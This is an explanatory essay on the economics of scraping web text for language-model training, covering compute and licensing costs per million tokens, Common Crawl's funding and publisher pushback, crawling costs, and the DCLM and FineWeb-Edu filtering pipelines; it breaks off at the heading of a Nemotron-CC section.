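# Is web scraping a cost-effective way to gather AI training data?

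## How to measure the cost and value of training text

Web scraping is the automatic copying of web pages, with or without the owners' permission. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have scraped most of their training text from the web. Scraping appeals to them because it is cheap. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, write that developers have historically gathered web text "for virtually no cost" and say they know of no payment to the people who wrote it.

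Developers now also spend money on licensing newspaper archives, hiring experts to write problems, and using models to rewrite existing pages. Scraping may not be the best use of that money, even if pages cost little to acquire. A fair comparison has to include the costs that come after a page is copied, because they make up most of the spending.

### From web page to training data

Collection starts with a crawler, a program that requests a page, saves it, and follows its links to more pages. The pages saved in one round are called a crawl. Many developers instead download the free archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied the web for years.

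A saved web page contains layout code, menus, cookie notices and advertisements as well as prose. Extraction software is meant to keep only the main text, but it makes mistakes, particularly with tables and formulas. Filters then remove documents, using either simple rules that throw out spam, near-duplicates or pages in the wrong language, or small models that score each document for quality. Finally, the developer splits the remaining text into tokens, the units a model processes. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words, or ten to eleven novels of 70,000 words each.

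In training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. Software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows more likely next time. The loss is the average error of these predictions, so a lower loss means better predictions.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats this prediction exercise over trillions of tokens and needs a wide variety of text. Kandpal and Raffel say it takes this much text because current models are inefficient at learning general knowledge of language and the world. No developer could afford to commission that much writing at ordinary wages, so the web became the default source.

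Post-training teaches the pretrained model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. It uses far less text than pretraining, but that text has to consist of examples of good answers, judgments about which of two answers is better, or tasks that come with a way to grade the result. Some of these tasks run inside a reinforcement learning (RL) environment, a simulated workplace or program in which the model makes attempts and receives automatic grades. The web has many finished documents but few records of someone doing a job step by step with a reliable check at the end. A source can therefore be excellent for pretraining and nearly useless for post-training, or the reverse.

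### Scraped, curated, licensed

"Scraped", "curated" and "licensed" describe different properties of a dataset, so the same dataset can be all three, although people often contrast scraped data with the other two. Scraped text already existed and was copied by a crawler, while commissioned text was written to order. Text is raw or curated depending on what the developer did to it before training, and it is licensed if the developer has permission to use it.

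| Text | Origin | Treatment | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh crawl of news sites | scraped | raw | unlicensed |
| The same crawl without its spam and duplicates | scraped | curated | unlicensed |
| Cleaned web pages under open licences | scraped | curated | licensed |
| A publisher's archive, delivered under contract | existing text, supplied by its owner | raw | licensed |
| Chemistry problems by hired chemists | commissioned | curated | licensed |

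Kandpal and Raffel list three collections of public-domain and permissively licensed text, each with hundreds of billions to trillions of words. The division into "scraped or commissioned" leaves out existing text that an owner can hand over, such as the publisher's archive.

*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) distinguishes several arrangements in the data market. The distinctions matter for cost because each kind of purchase buys something different. Under a licence for a whole archive, the buyer pays for access to existing material, usually for a limited time and without exclusivity. With annotation and cleaning services, the buyer pays for work on data it already has. With commissioning, the buyer pays for new material made to its specification. There is also an open commons of free public datasets, including Common Crawl, which holds down the prices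 that private sellers can ask. A developer can use all four for one model, and headlines about spending on "data" rarely specify which ones the money went on.

### What a million tokens cost

Cost-effectiveness here means the improvement in a model per dollar of total cost. The improvement may be a fall in loss or a rise in scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding. For text that a developer trains on once, the total cost is:

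**total cost = collection + processing + training compute + rights or expected liability**

Collection costs cover crawling, downloading, buying or commissioning the text, and processing costs cover extraction, filtering and any rewriting. The cost per usable token is the sum of both divided by the number of tokens kept after processing. If a developer spends $1 million collecting and processing a crawl of 100 trillion tokens and keeps 10 trillion, the text costs ten cents per million usable tokens. Dividing by the size of the crawl would give only one cent.

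The last term, expected legal liability, is the easiest to forget because, unlike a licence, it has no visible price. It is the possible legal payment for using unlicensed text, multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. In the United States, that probability depends heavily on fair use, the rule that allows some copying of protected works without permission. With invented numbers, a 5 percent chance of a $1 billion payment over a dataset of 10 trillion tokens comes to $50 million, or $5 per million tokens, far more than the ten cents spent on getting the text.

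Training compute can be estimated from a rule of thumb. Training takes about six arithmetic operations, or FLOP, per parameter per token: two to make the prediction, and four to work out the correction. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters. (Many large models use only part of their parameters on any one token, and only the active ones count.) A million tokens then needs

6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token × 10⁶ tokens = 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

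A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip developers use to train models, might do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that rate, it would process the million tokens in 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes. Renting the GPU for that long at $2 per hour would cost about $0.83.

The model size, speed and rent are illustrative, and the rent now looks low. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals of Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, was $2.74 per hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price, from 36 listings, was $3.53. Rents rose over the year while the prices customers pay to use AI models fell, according to Phillips's *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026). The table shows how the compute bill changes with rent and model size.

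| Active parameters | $2.00 per GPU-hour | $2.74 per GPU-hour | $3.53 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | $0.08 | $0.11 | $0.15 |
| 100 billion | $0.83 | $1.14 | $1.47 |
| 500 billion | $4.17 | $5.71 | $7.35 |

*Training compute per million tokens, one pass, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second.*

So a dollar per million tokens is a fair but rough estimate for a model with about 100 billion active parameters. It leaves out staff, failed runs and the smaller experiments that come before a large run. Developers that own their chips or sign long contracts don't pay the hourly market rate, and newer chips do more work per dollar than an H100.

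Even at this precision, the figure shows that nearly free text can still waste money. Training the example model on 10 trillion tokens costs $11.4 million at the completed-rental price. If 3 trillion of those tokens teach it nothing, the developer has wasted $3.4 million on them, however little it paid for the text. That is a small amount for a large company. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. But the waste is 30 percent of the cost of the run, and it stays 30 percent when the model is ten times larger. The GPU time could also have been used to train on better text.

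The other consequence is that any licence priced above about $1 per million tokens costs more than one pass of training on the text it covers. At $10 per million tokens, the licence costs nearly nine times as much as the compute. It can still be worth buying if the text improves the model enough. If scraped text costs $1.24 per million tokens (ten cents to collect and process, $1.14 to train on, and no legal risk), text with a $10 licence and the same other costs comes to $11.24. The licensed text then has to improve the model about nine times as much per token to be equally cost-effective. If the scraped text also carries the hypothetical $5 of expected liability, that multiple falls below two. Training on the licensed text for several epochs, or full passes, also changes the comparison, because the developer pays for compute each time but usually pays for the licence once.

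Paying people to write all the text from scratch would cost far more. Kandpal and Raffel estimated the replacement cost of the datasets behind 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, which is the cost of paying people to write the same amount of text. They assumed a writing speed of 30 words per minute, which leaves almost no time for thought, and a wage of $3.85 per hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At those rates, a million tokens would cost about $1,600. For every model they studied, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training, and for OpenAI's GPT-4 it would have cost about 300 times as much.

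These assumptions are deliberately low. The same method prices the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce before printing, or around $600,000 per million tokens. Kandpal and Raffel use the estimate to argue that developers owe writers compensation. Cost-effectiveness as defined here cannot settle that claim, because it counts only what the developer pays or risks having to pay, and so leaves out writers' unpaid labour. The estimate does show that commissioned text costs too much to replace the web token for token, so it has to be worth buying in much smaller amounts.

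Dollars per million tokens is a measure best suited to pretraining text. A post-training task may consist of a short prompt and an elaborate grading program, and its value has little to do with its length. The price per task is more informative for this material, and converting it to a price per token mainly shows how different the product is from pretraining text.

### Marginal and average value

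The average value of a dataset is its total contribution divided by its size. Its marginal value is what the next batch of text would add to a model already trained on the rest. The two can differ greatly, and a developer deciding whether to collect more text should look at the marginal value.

Returns shrink even when the quality of the text stays the same. Researchers usually describe the relationship with a power law, under which each doubling of the data removes a fixed percentage of the loss that more data could still remove. Suppose each doubling removes 18% and the removable loss at one trillion tokens is 100 points. The second trillion removes 18 points. Going from two trillion to four removes another 15, or about 7 per trillion, and going from four to eight removes 12, or 3 per trillion. The compute bill for each trillion is still about $1.14 million, so a dollar spent on the last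 four trillion tokens buys about a sixth of the improvement that a dollar spent on the second trillion does. The first trillion may still have been indispensable, because without it there would be no useful model to improve.

Texts also differ in value. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas observe that the marginal value of data depends on what the buyer already has and what the buyer wants to do. A thousand more recipe pages add little to a dataset with millions of them, but a thousand pages in a language that the dataset barely covers could add a lot. A web page therefore has no fixed value, and a low-quality page that is useless to one developer may help another that has run out of better text.

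Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that machine-learning research measures the contribution of data in technical units such as accuracy, while economists want it in prices. Nobody has a general way to convert a point of loss into dollars. The practical solution is to compare the models that different datasets produce on the same budget. Kandpal and Raffel propose research that would divide a fixed budget between acquiring text and training on it, and find the division that gives the best model. Most existing experiments instead hold compute fixed and treat the text as free, an assumption that fits a free crawl much better than a licensed archive.

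### The argument to be tested

The case against scraping draws on real changes in how developers work. They discard much of what a crawl contains, because strict filtering has produced better models, and some of them spend heavily on experts who write tasks for post-training. Put as an argument, it runs:

1. Low-quality crawled text adds little to a model.
2. Developers now pay for curated data.
3. So scraping no longer pays.

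## Common Crawl and the cost of collecting web pages

Scraping would stop being cost-effective if crawled text became too expensive to collect or did too little to improve a model. Collection costs are easier to check, because Common Crawl is a US nonprofit with public tax returns.

### What Common Crawl collects

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007 so that researchers without their own crawlers could study the web. By Common Crawl's own count, the archive now exceeds 10 pebibytes (about 11 million gigabytes) and grows by roughly two billion page captures a month. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) found that at least 64 percent of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

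Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, can't visit every page, so it ranks them, favouring sites only a few links away from the rest of the web. Before fetching a page, it checks the site's robots.txt, a text file in which owners list the crawlers they don't want. It also limits how often it contacts any one server and cuts off very large files. It saves each page as the server sends it, without running the JavaScript code a browser would run.

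Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that CCBot, the organization's crawler, captured 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks, and that 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive. The compressed raw pages take up 85 tebibytes, while the plain text extracted from them takes up only 6 tebibytes.

Amazon stores the archive for free, and users pay only for their own storage and computing. *Crawling a billion web pages in just over 24 hours, in 2025* (Chan, 2025) put Amazon's standard storage price at $0.022 per gigabyte per month. At that price, a copy of the raw August crawl costs about $1,900 a month to store, and a copy of the plain text costs about $130.

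### What the archive costs to make

For most of its life, the foundation ran on very little money. In *Financing Common Crawl*, Card found in its tax filings about $4 million in donations from Elbaz's family foundation between 2007 and 2022, plus $155,000 from Microsoft. Spending grew from $170,140 in 2022 to $600,149 in 2023 and $1,326,638 in 2024, according to Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*, a summary of the filings. Staff and consultants accounted for 73 percent of the 2024 total. Web hosting cost $68,728, according to the copy of the 2024 return on Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit filings.

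AI developers now pay a good part of Common Crawl's costs. Anthropic and OpenAI each gave $250,000 in 2023, according to the Common Crawl Foundation's 2023 *Return of Private Foundation*, and the same again in 2024. Their combined $500,000 a year equalled 83 percent of the foundation's spending in 2023 and 38 percent in 2024. The filings contradict *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), in which the foundation's executive director described donations from AI companies and other organisations as "a small fraction of our overall operating needs".

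A cost per token takes a few assumptions. Suppose Common Crawl publishes twelve crawls a year of two billion pages each, and a page holds 1,200 tokens on average. The page length comes from DCLM-Pool, a dataset that researchers made in 2024 by extracting the text of every page in the archive from before 2023. They got 240 trillion tokens from about 200 billion documents. The foundation's output and cost are then:

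12 × 2 billion pages × 1,200 tokens = 28.8 trillion tokens a year

$1.33 million ÷ 28.8 trillion tokens = about $0.05 per million tokens

This estimate is too low for two reasons. First, it leaves out Amazon's donated storage. At the price Chan used, storing the whole archive would cost about $2.8 million a year, twice the foundation's own budget. Including it brings the cost to 14 cents per million tokens. Second, the estimate counts text from repeat visits as new. If only a third of the pages are new, as in August 2026, a million tokens from new pages cost about 41 cents. The foundation's spending has probably also risen since 2024. It had about 18 staff in 2026, and PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* quotes Skrenta as putting the running cost at "millions of dollars". Doubling the foundation's own spending would raise the 41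 cents to 54 cents.

Even $0.54 per million tokens is only about half the roughly $1.14 of compute needed to train the 100-billion-parameter example model on them once, though a filter that keeps one token in ten would raise the collection cost to $5.40 per million usable tokens. But developers don't have to pay this cost, because Elbaz, Amazon and a handful of donors cover it. A developer that gave $250,000 in 2024 got access to a year of crawling for less than a fifth of what the foundation spent on it, and developers that gave nothing got the same access.

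### Why developers also run their own crawlers

Common Crawl is a sample of the web, and its main crawl engineer told Baack that the archive is "very, very small" compared with the number of existing addresses. A monthly crawl also misses most day-to-day changes, and it may hold only a few pages of a site with millions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta therefore run their own crawlers.

Fetching simple pages costs little. Chan, a programmer working alone, crawled 1.005 billion pages in 25.5 hours for $462, or 46 cents per million pages. He rented twelve machines from Amazon and split a list of the million most popular domains among them. On each machine, nine processes fetched pages and six searched them for links to visit next. In 2012, Nielsen spent just under $580 on a similar crawl of a quarter as many pages, described in *How to crawl a quarter billion webpages in 40 hours*, so the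 price per page fell by about 80 percent in thirteen years.

The cost fell even though crawling had become harder. Pages are much larger than in 2012, with a median of 138 kilobytes in one of Chan's test runs, and searching them for links took so much processor time that he had to switch to a faster program. Most sites now also encrypt their connections, and handling the encryption took a quarter of the processor time.

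The $462 covers only one successful run. It excludes Chan's labour, including a full Sunday spent restarting machines that had run out of memory, and an abandoned large experiment that cost about as much. He hadn't yet checked how many of the billion addresses were dead or led to something other than text. He also cut pages off at 250 kilobytes and kept them on the rented machines' own disks. Storing a crawl can easily cost more than making it. Moving a billion pages of that size to Amazon's storage service would have cost about $5,000 in request fees alone, and keeping them there about $5,500 a month.

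Spacing out requests as a courtesy to site owners also limits how much a crawler can collect from each site. Chan waited at least 70 seconds between requests to the same domain, which allows about 1,200 pages per domain per day. At that pace, copying a site with ten million pages would take 22 years. A developer that wants all of a large site has to either send requests much faster, and risk a block, or get the text directly from the owner.

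Other things raise the price:

- **Rendering.** Many pages are nearly empty until a browser runs their JavaScript. Chan skipped this step, and his machines spent less than 0.02 processor-seconds on each page. If a browser needed two seconds, the cost would rise about a hundredfold.
- **Blocking.** Some scrapers get around blocks with proxies, intermediaries that relay requests from many different internet addresses so that the site doesn't recognise a single crawler. Proxy services commonly charge by the gigabyte, so large pages cost more.
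- **Repeat visits.** A crawler has to return to a page to find out whether it has changed. In Common Crawl's August crawl, CCBot made three captures for every new address.

The table puts rough prices on these methods. The browser and proxy figures are assumptions, chosen to show the scale.

| Method | Per million pages | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chan's crawl of plain pages | $0.46 | $0.0004 |
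| The same, with a browser | $52 | $0.04 |
| Common Crawl's 2024 spending | $55 | $0.05 |
| Plain pages through proxies | $414 | $0.35 |
| Browser and proxies together | $6,050 | $5.04 |

*Assumes 1,200 tokens per page, two processor-seconds per rendered page, and proxies at $3 per gigabyte, with 138 kilobytes per plain page and 2 megabytes per rendered one.*

The cost of scraping a page depends mainly on whether the site blocks scrapers. Scraping ordinary pages costs a tiny fraction of what the compute to train on them costs, even when the scraper loads them in a browser. Scraping pages on sites that block aggressively can cost several times as much as that compute, so a licence might compete on price.

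Commercial crawlers also use Common Crawl's free archive to save money. Kagi, a paid search engine, processes more than 100 million pages a month. In *Crawling 100M pages at Kagi*, Altran, who helped build the system, explains that the crawler starts each new site with the pages Common Crawl already has, and judges this "orders of magnitude cheaper" than fetching them live. Kagi crawls live only for pages that are missing from the archive or out of date. It also limits how many pages it takes from each domain, because it prefers useful pages to complete coverage. A developer collecting training text can likewise start with the archive and crawl live only for missing or outdated pages.

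### How much text there is

Cheap collection is of limited use if there is little text left to collect. DCLM-Pool's 240 trillion tokens are counted before any filtering. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for the benefit of training on the same text more than once. The 90 percent interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Epoch AI projected that developers would use all of this text between 2026 and 2032 if datasets kept growing at the same rate.

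A developer that has already processed the Common Crawl archive gains only the new pages in later crawls. The August 2026 crawl has 0.7 billion new addresses, which hold about 0.8 trillion tokens at 1,200 tokens each. A year of similar crawls would add some 10 trillion tokens before filtering. If one token in ten survives, that leaves about a trillion usable tokens, a modest addition to a training set of 10 trillion or more. The first pass through the archive is a bargain that a developer can get only once, so later growth has to come from deeper crawling, new kinds of sources, or more work on text it already has.

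### What crawling costs websites

The site pays for each visit too, because its servers have to produce the page and its hosting company may charge for the data sent. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for image and video downloads had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs collecting material for AI. Bots made about 35 percent of its page views but 65 percent of its most expensive traffic. Human readers tend to want the same popular pages, which Wikimedia can serve from copies close to them. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come from its main data centres.

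Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, reported that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of its files in May 2024, almost 10 of them in one day. The bandwidth cost Read the Docs more than $5,000, or about 7 cents per gigabyte. At that rate, sending a million pages of the median size in Chan's test would cost their owners around $9, twenty times what Chan spent to fetch them. Even if compression shrank the pages by three quarters, the owners would still pay five times as much as Chan.

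None of this appears in a developer's accounts, so scraping looks cheaper to the developer than it is overall. Common Crawl reduces the waste, since one visit by CCBot can serve thousands of users who would otherwise send their own crawlers. Nielsen planned to publish his crawler's code in 2012 but reconsidered once he understood the burden crawlers place on websites.

### How websites have responded

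Website owners first responded by editing robots.txt. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training datasets, examined 14,000 web domains for *Consent in Crisis* (2024). It found that in a single year, new robots.txt restrictions had closed off about 5 percent of the tokens in C4, a widely used filtered crawl from 2019, and 28 percent of those from its most important and actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of the dataset. Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'* quotes an article in *The Atlantic* reporting that by late 2025, CCBot had become the scraper that the top 1,000 websites blocked most often.

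Robots.txt is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it. But Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, can refuse to deliver the page. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system called pay-per-crawl, in which a site sets a price per request and a crawler must accept that price to get the page. A fee of a tenth of a cent per page comes to $0.83 per million tokens, which is about 2,000 times what Chan paid to fetch his pages and close to the cost of training on them. A fee of one cent per page comes to $8.33 per million tokens.

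Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard launched in September 2025 with support from Reddit, Yahoo and other companies, lets a site publish its terms in a form that crawlers can read. The owner can ask for credit, a subscription, or a payment for each crawl or each AI answer that uses the page. RSL doesn't stop a crawler that ignores those terms, so enforcement depends on companies such as Cloudflare or on the courts.

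Publishers have also challenged the archive itself. In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl held millions of articles from newspapers and magazines that charge for access. Some sites send the full article and rely on JavaScript to hide it from people who haven't subscribed. CCBot never runs that code, so it saves the whole text. Reisner also found that Common Crawl's public search tool returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained its articles. PPC Land reported similar false results for more than 1,000 other domains. At least one publisher had concluded from the tool that its articles were gone.

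Skrenta denied that the foundation had lied to publishers. He wrote that CCBot doesn't log in to sites or evade restrictions, and that the search tool was never meant to confirm removals. He also explained that Common Crawl can't edit its archive files after publication without breaking them. When a publisher asks for removal, the foundation leaves its pages out of future crawls and hides the old ones from its search tools. Skrenta and Reisner therefore agree that the old articles are still in the files, which is what matters most to a developer.

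In late April 2026, the News/Media Alliance, a trade body for newspapers and magazines, demanded that Common Crawl stop copying its members' work without permission. Bloomberg reported in *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) that 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, had opted out. Tobitt (2026) reported in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that a second trade body, Digital Content Next, had sent a cease-and-desist letter that also covered articles already in the archive.

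### Have these measures raised developers' costs?

No developer has published what it spends on crawling, so the evidence is indirect. Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reported 2.61 billion pages from 47 million hosts. The August 2026 crawl had 18 percent fewer pages, with 2.14 billion from 40.2 million hosts. Blocking may have contributed to the fall, but Common Crawl also decides how much to crawl, and comparing two crawls isn't enough to separate these causes.

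A better test is whether a model gets worse when its developer respects the blocks. A paper presented in 2025 at COLM, a conference on language models, compared models trained with and without sites that had opted out through robots.txt. As Common Crawl notes, the difference in general knowledge was close to zero. Most common facts appear on so many sites that losing some sites hardly matters. Models did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine when the training text left out the major publishers. The models in the paper had only 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models can absorb more rare facts, so they may lose more.

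Blocking also doesn't remove text that developers already hold, and an old copy of an encyclopaedia article or programming guide keeps most of its value for pretraining. But it raises the price of recent news and specialist writing, because an old crawl is a poor substitute and the owner can refuse access or charge for it.

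## DCLM and Nemotron-CC: what filtering and rewriting a crawl buys

Crawled text is cheap to collect, but developers throw most of it away before training. Whether scraping is cost-effective therefore depends on how good the remaining text is and how much it costs to find. Before 2024, public evidence on the quality of training text was poor, because groups that tested a new dataset often changed the model or the amount of training as well. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test bed, DataComp for Language Models (DCLM), that held everything fixed except the text, and reported 416 experiments in it.

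### The DCLM pipeline, step by step

In each experiment, the researchers made a dataset, trained a model on it with a fixed recipe, and gave the model 53 tests. The models had between 412 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The two scores that matter here are CORE and MMLU. CORE averages 22 tests of reading, common sense and factual knowledge, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, so guessing scores about 25. Datasets that did well with small models usually did well with larger ones too (the correlation between the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion scales was 0.96), so the researchers could run most trials on small models, which cost less to train.

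The raw material was DCLM-Pool, the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text from before 2023.

**Text extraction.** Common Crawl's ready-made plain text contains a lot of menus and other boilerplate. Li and colleagues re-extracted the text from the raw pages with a program called resiliparse. This raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's CORE score from 20.7 to 24.1. Another program, trafilatura, raised it to 24.5 but ran eight times slower.

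**Language and repetition rules.** The next step applies simple rules from RefinedWeb, an earlier filtered crawl. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much text each rule leaves on its own in a random sample of the pool. The English-language rule leaves 28 percent of the tokens. A rule against repeated lines and phrases leaves 45 percent, and a rule that requires at least two common words such as "the" or "with" leaves 50 percent. All the rules together leave 13 percent. If the three rules above worked independently, they alone would leave only 6 percent, so they must often reject the same pages.

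DCLM's software removes duplicates by keeping a compact record of the passages it has seen and dropping those that come up again. Li and colleagues tried two methods and found almost no difference in the resulting models. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed near-copies from 15 trillion tokens of English Common Crawl text, which left 3.7 trillion.

However, removing every copy can make the data worse. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) worked backwards from the newest of 96 crawls, deleting any page they had already kept. This removed 90 percent of the text in one crawl from 2013. They trained one model on the text they had kept from that crawl and another on the text they had removed, and the model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text was full of advertisements and lists of keywords, probably because good pages stay online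 and turn up again in later crawls, while junk disappears. They got better results by removing duplicates only within each crawl.

The last step filters pages for quality with fastText, a small program that classifies a document by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. Li and colleagues trained it on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web pages. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by AI models. The other half were popular answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier scored every page by how much it resembled the good examples, and the researchers kept the top 10 percent.

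The choice of examples mattered. At the 6.9-billion scale, this classifier led to a CORE score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 for one that used Wikipedia as its model of good text. Loosening the cut-off to keep the top 20 percent lowered the score to 38.7. More expensive methods did no better. Asking a 7-billion-parameter language model whether each page was suitable for training gave a lower score than fastText did, and human judgments of quality were of little use for choosing pages. Ranking sites by how many others link to them didn't help either.

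| Step | Tokens left | What the test compared | CORE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 100% | Common Crawl's plain text and resiliparse, 1.4 billion parameters | 20.7 → 24.1 |
| Rules | 13% | C4 and RefinedWeb, 6.9 billion parameters | 34.2 → 36.9 |
| Duplicates and classifier | 2.1% | the same text without and with the classifier, 6.9 billion parameters | 39.7 → 44.1 |

*Shares from Mohri and colleagues, scores from Li and colleagues. The rows use different training settings, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.*

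The middle row is the weakest evidence, because C4 and RefinedWeb differ in more than their rules. The last row is the cleanest comparison. In that test, the classifier also raised the MMLU score from 25.5, which is no better than guessing, to 38.3 with the same model, number of training tokens and compute.

The finished dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6 percent of the pool. The 2.1 percent in the table comes from a sample of 670 million tokens, and a small sample probably has fewer duplicate pages to remove.

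### FineWeb-Edu: a large model trains a small one to grade

Penedo and colleagues built their classifier differently. Filtering rules and duplicate removal had reduced their text from 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion and then to 15 trillion, which they published as FineWeb. They then used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, to grade 460,000 of these pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt specified primary and middle school level, because the model otherwise favoured highly technical pages.

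Having a model of that size read all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb would have cost about $4 million. Reading takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the job would have needed roughly 1.5 million GPU-hours, at $2.74 per hour, the October 2026 rental price of an H100. Penedo and colleagues instead used the grades to train a much smaller classifier, which turns each page into a list of numbers representing its content and computes a grade from them. Running it over FineWeb took 6,000 H100-hours, or about $16,400 at the same price. The grades from the large model cost almost nothing by comparison, because it would need only about 50 GPU-hours to read 460,000 pages.

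Keeping only pages with a grade of at least 3 left a 1.3-trillion-token dataset called FineWeb-Edu. Penedo and colleagues trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens each, one on FineWeb and one on FineWeb-Edu. Training on FineWeb-Edu raised the score on MMLU from 33 to 37 percent and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent.

### What it costs to process a kept token

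The DCLM pipeline processes 63 tokens for every one it keeps, so the cost of each kept token includes the cost of processing rejected pages. Most of this work runs on ordinary processors.

Suppose that extraction, rule-based filtering and duplicate removal take a tenth of a processor-second per page, and that a processor rents for nine cents an hour. Processing DCLM-Pool's 200 billion pages would then take 5.6 million processor-hours and cost $500,000, or 13 cents per million kept tokens. If extraction accounts for half of that time, using the slower extraction program, which takes eight times as long, would raise the cost to $2.25 million for text that scored about the same.

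The classifier adds little to the cost. FineWeb-Edu's classifier cost about 1.3 cents per million tokens kept, and fastText costs even less. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a family of small models, also used fastText because classifiers based on language models cost much more to run.

Finding the right way to process a crawl costs more than processing it. Penedo and colleagues used an estimated 80,000 H100-hours to train more than 70 trial models. Li and colleagues used about 1.2 million H100-hours for the whole DCLM project, including its final models.

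| Work | Total cost | Per million kept tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM: extraction, rules and duplicates | $500,000 | $0.13 |
| DCLM: all model training | $3.3 million | $0.87 |
| FineWeb: trial models | $219,000 | $0.01 |
| FineWeb-Edu: running the classifier | $16,400 | $0.01 |

*GPU time at $2.74 per hour. The first row rests on the assumed processing time. FineWeb's trial models are divided over its 15 trillion tokens.*

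A developer that downloads one of these datasets pays none of this, since both are free. One that builds its own can copy the published recipe and skip most of the trials. Staff and storage cost extra. DCLM-Pool takes up 370 terabytes, which would cost about $8,100 a month to store at the Amazon price that Chan used.

Collection costs more than processing. Common Crawl spends five cents per million tokens, which comes to $3.16 per million tokens kept at DCLM's survival rate, although developers pay little of that cost.

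### What a filter is worth

A filter is worth the training compute it saves. In the DCLM experiments, a model with 2.8 billion parameters trained on 56 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline scored 37.1 on CORE, the same as a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens of C4. The first took 740 H100-hours and the second 3,700, so the better text cut the compute to a fifth and saved about $8,100. It also produced a smaller model, which is cheaper to run.

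Processing 56 billion tokens at 13 cents per million costs about $7,400, so the filter barely pays for itself if it is used for only one small model. But processing a token costs the same whatever the size of the model, while the saving grows with the model. Training the 100-billion-parameter example model costs about $1.14 per million tokens. If filtered text still cut the compute to a fifth, each million tokens of it would replace $5.70 of training on C4, a saving of $4.56, or 35 times the cost of processing.

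The fivefold saving is only a guide. Nobody has shown that it holds for a model of 100 billion parameters, and a developer with much more compute may run out of filtered text. C4 is also a filtered dataset, so the comparison is between strict and light filtering. The two models were shown to be equal only on CORE. Neither did better than guessing on MMLU, so their scores on that test don't show whether one is better.

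FineWeb-Edu allows a similar calculation with models of equal size. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after training on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. It needed about 300 billion tokens to reach the same score with Matrix, the next-best public dataset on that test. Training on the extra 262 billion tokens would have cost about $5,100 in compute, while running the classifier to obtain 38 billion kept tokens costs about $480. So even with a very small model, the classifier saves about ten times what it costs to run, leaving aside the rest of the pipeline.

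The largest DCLM model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, including some code and mathematics. It scored 57.1 on CORE and 63.7 on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher, with 57.6 and 66.2, but used 6.6 times as much compute. At the efficiency assumed for the example model, the extra compute would cost about $1.2 million. Saving that amount would pay for one run of the pipeline, but not for the $3.3 million of model training used to develop the recipe. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the data, because Meta also trained its model differently and the DCLM model was weaker at code and mathematics.

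### Nemotron-CC: keeping more of the crawl

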